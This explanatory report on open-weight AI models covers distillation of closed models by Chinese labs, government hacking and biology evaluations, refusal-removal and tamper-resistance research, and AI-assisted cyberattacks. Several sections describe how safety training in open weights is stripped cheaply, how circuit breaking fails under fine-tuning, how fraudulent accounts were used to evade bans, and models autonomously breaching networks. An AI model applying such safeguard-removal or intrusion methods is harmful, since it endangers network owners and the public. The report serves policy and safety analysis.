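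So far the damage is hard to see in sales. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, the year Chinese models took the lead in downloads. It might have risen faster without cheap competitors, and their effect could grow as open models improve.

### Skills, computing power and the spread of technology

Some scholars think a country can gain the most from AI without having the best or most popular model. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that a country's rise depends on how well it spreads such technologies through its whole economy over several decades, whereas a common view holds that a country rises by inventing and dominating an important new industry.

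In the late nineteenth century, Germany dominated the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts through many American industries, helped by colleges that trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of computer chip, but the United States used computers more widely, partly because its universities taught more people computer science.

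If AI follows this pattern, open weights help by making the technology cheaper to adopt, but they help every country with the skills to use them. The United States, with its many engineers who can adapt Qwen, might gain more from it than China does. Nagle's study of France suggests something similar.

Ding's theory rests on a few historical cases, and AI could differ from them. Installing and adapting earlier technologies took many trained people, but AI can already do part of that work. A country with the best models might also use them to speed up its research, which would make a lead of a few months more valuable than it was in chemicals or electronics. In that case, the strongest closed models would matter more than Ding's theory implies.

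The Tony Blair Institute expects most of AI's value to come from applications and from complementary assets such as data, skilled staff and computing power. It advises countries that cannot compete with the United States or China against training national models from scratch, because the models would fall behind within months and would still need foreign chips. It recommends adapting existing open models instead, mainly to train people who can adapt later models. The institute also warns that open weights do not make a country independent while a few foreign companies control the chips and cloud services.

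Cursor had most of these assets before it used Kimi. VentureBeat reported that, according to a Cursor staff member, the original model accounted for about a quarter of the computing used for Composer 2, and Cursor's own training for the rest. Cursor also had paying customers, records of how programmers work and access to American chips. In April 2026 SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. Moonshot had supplied the base for Cursor's main model, but Moonshot's licence gave it no share of that price.

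## Whether open release helps rivals catch up

Critics of open release fear that it helps rivals, above all China, catch up with American AI. Published weights give a rival almost all of a model's value as a tool and as a starting point for its own models, but they reveal much less about how to build such a model.

If an American company published its best model's weights, a Chinese army unit could use the model to summarise intercepted messages, and a Chinese company could fine-tune it into a product without paying for the original training. Their engineers would also learn the architecture, because nobody can run a model without it. But they would not learn from the weights what data the Americans had used or which experiments had failed. When DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025, it also published a paper on its method but did not release the data or training code. Hugging Face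 then started the Open-R1 project to reconstruct them.

### Llama in Chinese military research

The best-known military use of an American open model is ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering military questions. Six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, built it from an early 13-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama, according to *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters report republished by Dawn.

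The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* explains how such projects adapt Llama cheaply using low-rank adaptation. The researchers leave each large grid of weights, W, unchanged and add the product of two thin grids, B and A, so the model uses W + BA. A 5,120 by 5,120 grid has about 26 million weights. If B has only eight columns and A only eight rows, the researchers train only 81,920 new numbers, about 0.3 percent as many.

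ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another model adapted from Llama, on tests that count the words an answer shares with a reference answer. It also correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory, which Vicuna failed to do. These are modest achievements, and Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do. The researchers did not say whether the army had put it into service.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called ChatBIT's 100,000 military dialogue records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens that most models train on. The comparison is a little unfair, because Llama already had general language skills and the records only had to add military vocabulary. Still, such a small dataset was unlikely to give ChatBIT abilities far beyond Llama's.

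Researchers at AVIC, a state aircraft maker, used Llama 2 in simulated air combat. The model chose broad settings for jamming enemy radar, while a second system made quick adjustments. Jamestown Foundation reports that this raised the jamming score by 25 to 31 percent. The score came from the researchers' own simulation, so it does not show how the system would perform against real radar.

Keeping Llama's weights closed would have made this work harder, but Chinese military researchers also used closed American models. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) summarises a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents. In one project, a military intelligence and cyber unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries. The finished model could run entirely on military networks.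 Today such a unit could download Qwen or DeepSeek instead, and Chinese state bodies already use both.

### Borrowed designs and borrowed weights

In 2023 several Chinese companies borrowed Llama's architecture. Alibaba's engineers wrote that their first Qwen models used a modified version of it, and DeepSeek's first general language model followed it closely. The start-up 01.AI drew criticism when outsiders noticed that its Yi-34B model used Llama's architecture with two components renamed.

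All three companies trained their own weights from scratch. They needed Llama's design, which Meta could have published without the weights, although having a working model to test and compare with probably saved them time. Some of that design came from China. Llama tracks word order with a method that researchers at Zhuiyi Technology in Shenzhen published in 2021.

In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned two Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems that its R1 model had helped to solve. But these were smaller models released alongside R1, which DeepSeek had built on its own V3 model. By that summer, Chinese open models had passed American ones in total downloads, and American models were less useful as a starting point.

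American researchers were soon building on Chinese weights. In early 2025 a team led from Stanford fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from Google's closed Gemini model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia chips, and the resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on some competition mathematics. Cursor later built its Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi and trained it with a version of a method DeepSeek had published. Both cases show how much a skilled team can gain from a rival's weights, and that American companies would lose something if both countries stopped publishing.

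### How distillation works

The Stanford team used distillation to obtain Gemini's skills. In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the useful answers and trains a "student" model to predict them. The student assigns a probability q to each token the teacher wrote, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce −log q, which raises q.

Someone who holds the teacher's weights can train a student model better than a customer of a closed model can. The teacher assigns a probability pᵢ to every possible next token, perhaps 100,000 of them, and the student can learn from all these probabilities by reducing −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, where qᵢ is the probability the student assigns to the same token. Customers of a closed model usually see only the token it chose. The holder of the weights can also generate as many answers as their chips allow, with no provider able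 to cut off their access.

Distillation can also involve more than copying answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude to grade answers during training and to write out the reasoning behind them. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation lets Chinese teams reuse the result of one expensive query many times, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

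### Accusations and replies

In February 2026 OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride on the capabilities" of American labs, as Taipei Times (2026) reported. Anthropic made its accusations against three companies that month and added Alibaba in June. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from an American think tank, collects the figures:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills sought, according to Anthropic |
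|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | Software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding, use of tools |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Coding, use of tools, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, avoiding censored topics |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says the companies together used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts, many of them through resellers. It linked Moonshot to the traffic by matching details of the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees. It also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

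In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accused six companies of distillation and called it the "critical core" of the companies' AI development. The three American security agencies also backed the White House's July accusation that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3.

Moonshot denied that K3 relied on distillation and credited its own innovations, according to ChinaTechNews. DeepSeek's researchers had written in 2025 that R1 did not learn from reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, though web pages in its base model's training data might contain text written by those models. China's commerce ministry called the agencies' allegations groundless. It said companies everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and it threatened countermeasures if the United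 States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

### What the evidence shows

Chinese developers have certainly trained on American models' answers, since some have described doing so. AsiaOne cites a 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training data for smaller Qwen models. The scale of the covert campaigns is less certain, because the figures come from Anthropic and SCSP says nobody has independently verified them.

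The agencies' advisory has a more obvious weakness, because its account of DeepSeek cannot be right as written. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 appeared. DeepSeek may have used them for later models. The advisory's list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose licence lets anyone use it freely.

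The agencies say the six companies extracted billions of tokens through distillation. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so even ten billion would be less than a thousandth of that total. Distilled answers therefore could not have replaced the initial training. They could still have made a large difference in the later stages, when developers teach a model to reason or use tools, because a small set of good examples can improve those skills substantially.

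The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites K3's uneven skills as further support for the accusations. K3 is close to the best models on general tests but much weaker at hacking, a subject on which Anthropic's filters block advanced requests. A model trained on Claude's answers might well have this gap, but so might one whose developer had put less work into hacking.

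People with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

A better test began in September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences against distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because of these defences, according to a person familiar with the matter. In October, DeepSeek researchers estimated that the gap between the best American and Chinese models, then three to six months, would grow to nine months if distillation became impossible, according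 to reporting by The Information cited in Parekh's *AI* (2026). If they are right, distillation saves Chinese developers three to six months, which is valuable but accounts for far from all of their progress.

### What withholding weights still protects

Rivals can copy some of a closed model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a method called distillation, so withholding weights protects a lead less than it seems to. Even if a government stopped every American open release, rivals would still learn from Claude and GPT. If a Chinese company then publishes its distilled model, as Anthropic warns, the copied abilities spread to everyone, probably without the original safeguards.

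Distilling a closed model copies only some of its skills, though, and the distiller has to pay for the answers and needs chips to train the student model. The closed developer can also give suspicious customers worse answers. Publishing a model's weights gives rivals all of its abilities at once, including those that filters would have hidden. This difference matters most for abilities such as advanced hacking, which developers can keep out of a model's answers but cannot reliably remove from its weights.

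### Computing power as a limit

A rival that obtains weights still needs chips to run them and many more to train a successor. Epoch AI's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has room for Huawei chips equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The group counted cooling units in satellite images, estimated how much electricity the chips could use, and worked out how many would fit. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power.

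An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips achieve 40 percent of that, Horinger could repeat Kimi K2.5's training, which took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, in roughly two days. Training a model that needed 100 times as many operations would take almost seven months at Horinger but about two weeks at Colossus 2. Developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, so the American advantage grows as models get larger.

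Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, so the capacity of one site understates the computing power they can use. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites an estimate that this rented computing is equivalent to about 1 million H100s in 2026, or 12 times the capacity of the Horinger site. Since 19 November, an American rule has required licences for much of this access. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Huawei cannot easily fill the gap. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's chips will provide about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia's.

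A shortage of chips would therefore limit how many people China could serve with an American model, how many AI agents it could run at once, and how quickly it could build on the model. It would hardly limit an intelligence office or a hacking team, since Moonshot recommends a minimum of 64 chips for Kimi K3, a tiny fraction of Horinger's more than 110,000. The shortage also makes published weights more valuable to a rival, because they contain the results of training that the rival doesn't have enough chips to do itself.

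### How much American openness explains

In November 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tested Moonshot's new open model, Kimi K2 Thinking. It found that the model was the most capable from China so far but still behind the leading American ones. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved in five of the eight tests.

| Test | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking |
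|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software flaws (CVE-Bench) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 |
| Security puzzles (Cybench) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| Repairing programs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 |
| Competition maths (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 84.3 |

Kimi was close to GPT-5 on science questions but well behind on practical work with software, where it also trailed the older Opus 4. It beat gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, on seven of the eight tests. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, could have learned something from gpt-oss, but copying that model alone would not have brought Kimi to this level.

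The gap has changed unevenly since then. On an Epoch AI index that combines many tests, SCSP puts China's best model about 26 points behind in September 2023, 3 behind in January 2025 and 9 behind that November. It later puts Kimi K3 at 158 and Fable 5 at 163. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that developers in blind tests preferred K3 to every leading American model for designing web pages and similar work.

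American open releases probably helped China progress in 2023, when Llama gave Chinese developers a proven design and a model to experiment with. They have helped little since, because Chinese companies have trained their own models and overtaken the American open ones. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that restricting American open weights would therefore not slow China and would only push other countries towards Chinese models.

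That argument is convincing for models like gpt-oss, but past releases don't show what would happen if an American company released something much stronger, because since ChatGPT appeared, none has published the weights of a model that clearly led the field. If Anthropic published Fable's weights, Chinese users would immediately have a model at Fable's level, and Chinese developers could distil it without restriction. America would keep its advantage in chips but lose the months of lead that its closed models now provide.

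## What changes when an open model has dangerous capabilities

If Anthropic published Fable's weights, Chinese developers would gain, but criminals and lone amateurs could also download them and get all of the model's skills in hacking and biology. Government tests show that open models became much better at hacking during 2026, though there is less evidence on biological weapons.

### What counts as dangerous

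Developers usually define a dangerous capability by the harm it would make easier. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI rates a model "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat.

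OpenAI's top level, "Critical", is far more demanding. A model reaches it in hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. An exploit is a program or input that uses a flaw to make software do what an attacker wants. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

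The skills that make a model dangerous are also useful for defence. A programmer has to find a flaw before fixing it, and often writes an exploit to prove that the flaw is real and the fix works. A scientist developing a vaccine may need to grow a virus and work out why an experiment failed, as would someone making a biological weapon. Developers therefore find it hard to remove the dangerous uses of a skill without making the model worse at legitimate work.

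### The lag in hacking

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first comparison of open and closed models' hacking skills. AISI tested two open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, in two ways.

The first test had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a badly designed cipher. Eighteen needed technical knowledge but little security experience, and the eight hardest usually needed more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

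The second test, "The Last Ones", simulated a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best models at hacking.

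AISI concluded that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. V4-Pro's result on the simulated network implies a longer lag for that model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a separate index from Epoch AI to compare Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 with the best closed models, and found a lag similar to AISI's estimate.

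The open models were also much cheaper to use. The table compares each with the closed model nearest to it in ability. The cost per task covers only tasks that both models solved every time. A network run means 100 million tokens.

| Models compared | Cost per task | Cost per network run |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 | $6.12 and $15.17 | $46 and $85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 | $0.28 and $12.50 | $1.19 and $85 |

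An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.5, though this helps only if some of those runs succeed. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other hosts, so actual costs may differ.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not adapt them or its software to get the best results. But the simulated network had no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms. The tests also did not cover biology. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched predate April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. AISI did not know whether open models would make the same advances.

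### The Kimi K3 test

The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in the days before Moonshot published the model's weights. They reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the leading American models reached 28.5. As TechInformed explains, the later steps take more work and more specialised knowledge, so the difference between the models is larger than the difference in steps, and a model that reaches step 17 has done less than half of the job.

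K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models had succeeded in six and seven out of ten. The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gave it a way in. Ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate well, since one success is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

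Even a low success rate can be useful to a criminal who doesn't care which company is the victim. If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attacks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 10 percent, 22 attacks give a 90 percent chance. The calculation assumes that the attacks are independent and that nobody notices the failures, so it fits neglected networks better than ones whose owners watch for intruders.

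In the other test, ExploitBench, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, into exploits, and earned points for partial progress. K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 never reached the final stage, in which the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The most capable models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

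K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions still have them. A criminal could therefore find K3 more useful than a more capable American model that refuses to help.

The assessment was preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and they based their overall rating on ExploitBench alone.

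### From weak networks to defended ones

Three months later, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with much more training after the initial stage. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new networks, all better protected than The Last Ones. The table shows how often each model completed the attack, using figures from Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026).

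| Network | Main difficulty | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Antivirus on every machine, signed traffic | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Attack starts outside, machines are patched | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | No deliberately planted route in | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Kimi and Mythos 5 were clearly close, and a difference of one success does not show that Kimi is the better hacker. Kimi arrived about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so the lag had hardly changed since July. But the level of skill that anyone could download had risen. In June the best open model had stalled a third of the way through a network with no security software. By November an open model could sometimes get past antivirus and take over a network set up according to basic official guidance.

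Kimi refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to modify it. Each successful run cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, the average cost of a complete break-in was about $140 on the first network and $420 on the second.

No open model is known to be near the closed frontier of December 2026. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, a simulated network of a company doing sensitive research, in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The network has separate systems for offices, administrators and researchers. The models started with a connection to it but no password, and had to take control of the research computers. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and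 built their own tools. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-run company's network. Nobody was watching for intruders, one of Windows' main protections for passwords was off, and the machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected systems more directly than AISI had intended. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. OpenAI's own early tests could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

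According to Faisal, AISI expects open models to reach today's closed frontier during 2027. That forecast assumes open models' lag stays about the same, as it has through one large jump so far.

### Biological evidence

Biological risk is harder to measure because nobody can ethically test whether a model helps someone make a weapon. Zhang describes three substitutes: automated tests of knowledge and reasoning, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from a model, and trials that compare people who have a model with people who don't.

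OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss is the most thorough published study of an open model before its release. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often their models refused harmful requests, which is a poor measure of the risk from a model that users can alter. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI instead altered gpt-oss as a capable attacker might. They assumed the attacker had skilled staff and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but could not train such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals without reducing its general ability, then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in hacking.

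The biology version performed about as well as o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. In outside tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. It answered written questions very well but remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness.

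Training in hacking made little difference. The altered model scored below o3 on every hacking test and could not complete any of the simulated networks without hints. Most of its failures came from poor planning and poor tool use rather than a lack of security knowledge.

Wallace and colleagues reasonably concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little, if anything, to the biological capabilities of open models. Their comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added, because they did not give the rival open models the same extra training. But they used fairly simple tools and a small set of training examples, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of the model.

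The finding that extra training barely improves hacking may not hold for newer models. Moonshot made K3 much better at hacking with further training, and K3's weights were already public. Few outsiders could match Moonshot's resources, but a state might. A test of the model as released may therefore not show how capable a well-funded group could make it.

Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 without a safety evaluation, so outside researchers did one and published it that spring. They found that K2.5 was about as capable as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on tests relevant to chemical, biological and other weapons, but refused far fewer dangerous requests. One of the researchers removed nearly all the remaining refusals with less than $500 of computing. K2.5 was competent at hacking but could not match the best closed models at finding and exploiting flaws by itself.

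The comparison with Opus 4.5 is worrying because Anthropic had added stronger safeguards even to an earlier model, Opus 4, in case it could help people make such weapons. K2.5's users can get comparable knowledge without those safeguards.

Trials with people show that models help with planning. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory, compared with people who had only the internet. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54 percent of the group using models would have. AISI also found that the best models gave up to 90 percent better advice than human experts on experiments that had gone wrong. It tested models released up to October 2025, most of them closed. Open models probably matched much of this performance during 2026, if their lag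 in biology resembles their lag elsewhere.

Carrying out a plan in a laboratory is harder. In the summer of 2025 the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks similar to those needed to build a virus. About 5 percent of those with language models completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7 percent of those with only the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant. The group with models did somewhat better on most individual tasks, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

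Together, these studies suggest that open models can give novices expert-level written advice, but that by mid-2025 such advice had not clearly made novices more successful at laboratory work. That second finding may not hold for today's models or for people who already have laboratory training.

### Which safeguards survive release

Closed developers can back up a model's trained refusals with filters, monitoring and bans. OpenAI reports that in its tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also sets stricter limits for accounts it considers risky.

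When someone runs an open model privately, the only safeguards are those built into the weights, mainly the model's training to refuse harmful requests. AISI says this training is often easy to reverse, and versions of many open models with the refusals removed are already available online.

Refusals are fragile because the training that produces them usually changes which requests a model answers but leaves its knowledge mostly intact, so someone else can bring that knowledge back. Researchers have tried making a model's protections harder to undo and keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

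### Tamper-resistant training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at AISI, the University of Oxford and the non-profit research group EleutherAI tested both remedies in *Deep Ignorance* (2025).

For the first, they used circuit breaking, which trains a model so that dangerous material scrambles its internal activity while ordinary material leaves that activity unchanged. They also tried a version that trained the model against simulated interference with its internal workings.

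These methods worked well against people who only asked the model questions, but much less well against people who could change its weights. In earlier research, attackers had undone tamper-resistant training within several hundred steps of further training, and often far fewer (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights). O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking also failed quickly when they trained the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles. A hospital that fine-tuned such a model on its own clinical notes could remove the protection by accident.

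### Filtering the training data

The second remedy did better. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They searched every document for technical terms linked to biological threats. In the strictest version, they removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8 percent of the main training text. In another version, for the last part of training, they used a small AI model to check the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

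On one of the biology tests, the filtered models scored no better than chance, and filtering did not reduce their general knowledge. They then resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as the earlier methods had withstood. However, this attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, so it does not show how well the models would resist an attack by a state.

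Filtering has a serious gap, because the filtered models could still use an answer when the researchers gave them a passage containing it. A model connected to a search engine could find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who could search for the passage would gain little from the model. This is true of simple facts, but less so of work that requires combining many sources. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models worse at using supplied passages, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied text. The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, but this sometimes improved their test scores.

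The models in these experiments were about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the tests measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to make anything. A larger model might infer some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary biology in its training data.

Two companies have published less encouraging results for much larger models. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of data it used from several other biology collections. Wallace and colleagues found that the resulting model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. Reducing the training data on a subject apparently achieves much less than removing almost all of it.

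Moonshot AI tried to limit the hacking ability of K3.1 Pro by filtering its training data. During training, its engineers noticed that the model was getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. They traced this to security material in its general training text and security tasks in its later training. They removed both before the release but kept ordinary programming tasks. In Moonshot's own test on recent flaws in software such as Linux, a version trained without these removals wrote working exploits for 90.5 percent of the flaws within three attempts. The published version failed twice as often but still wrote working exploits for 81 percent.

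The difference between the two subjects probably explains much of this. Knowledge about a dangerous virus appears in a fairly small set of specialised documents, which a developer can leave out of the training data. Hacking depends heavily on understanding programs, and a developer cannot remove that understanding without ruining the model for programmers. Filtering is therefore more promising against biological weapons than against hacking.

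Moonshot relies on timing for the rest. It says its open weights should not advance the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro was still worse at hacking than closed models that had been public for at least three months. AISI's results are consistent with that. But this standard allows more dangerous open models as closed models improve. Moonshot could follow it and still publish a model almost as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra three months after Astra went on sale, even if defenders had not used those months to prepare.

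## Whether attackers or defenders gain more from open models

The AI Security Institute tested what open models could do to simulated networks. By autumn 2026, attackers were using open models against real networks. Defenders use the same models, though few have published accounts of their work.

### The rise in attacks

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC said attackers were combining automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models.

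These tools, known as agentic offensive frameworks, let a model plan an attack, run hacking programs, read the results and choose what to try next. Their makers intended them for red teaming, in which a security team attacks an organisation with its permission to find weaknesses. The NCSC named Artex as the framework attracting the most attention. Attackers reportedly used Artex in a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

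The frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker chose the target and asked a model to find a way in, without explaining how. Within 90 minutes, the model had found and exploited a flaw that let it insert its own commands into a database, a type programmers have known about since the 1990s.

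The NCSC likewise found that none of the attacks it had seen exploited new weaknesses. An exposed access key might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an AI agent can find it in minutes. The agency said standard security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The frameworks also generate a lot of network activity, so defenders can detect them easily, although later versions may be stealthier.

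The attacks have strained some companies that help victims. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reports that some firms blame AI for the extra work, though not all agree that the industry is struggling to keep up.

### How much of the rise open weights explain

In its account, the NCSC does not say how many of the attacks used open models and how many used resold access to closed ones. Even those figures would not show how many attacks open weights had caused, because an attacker who could not download a model might have paid a reseller instead. But a closed developer can find and ban a reseller's accounts, while nobody can withdraw a downloaded model, so open weights guarantee attackers a minimum level of capability.

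The timing doesn't settle the matter either. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in late July. In late September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The later increase could be due to the spread of Artex and similar frameworks, or to attackers needing a couple of months to put the summer's models to use.

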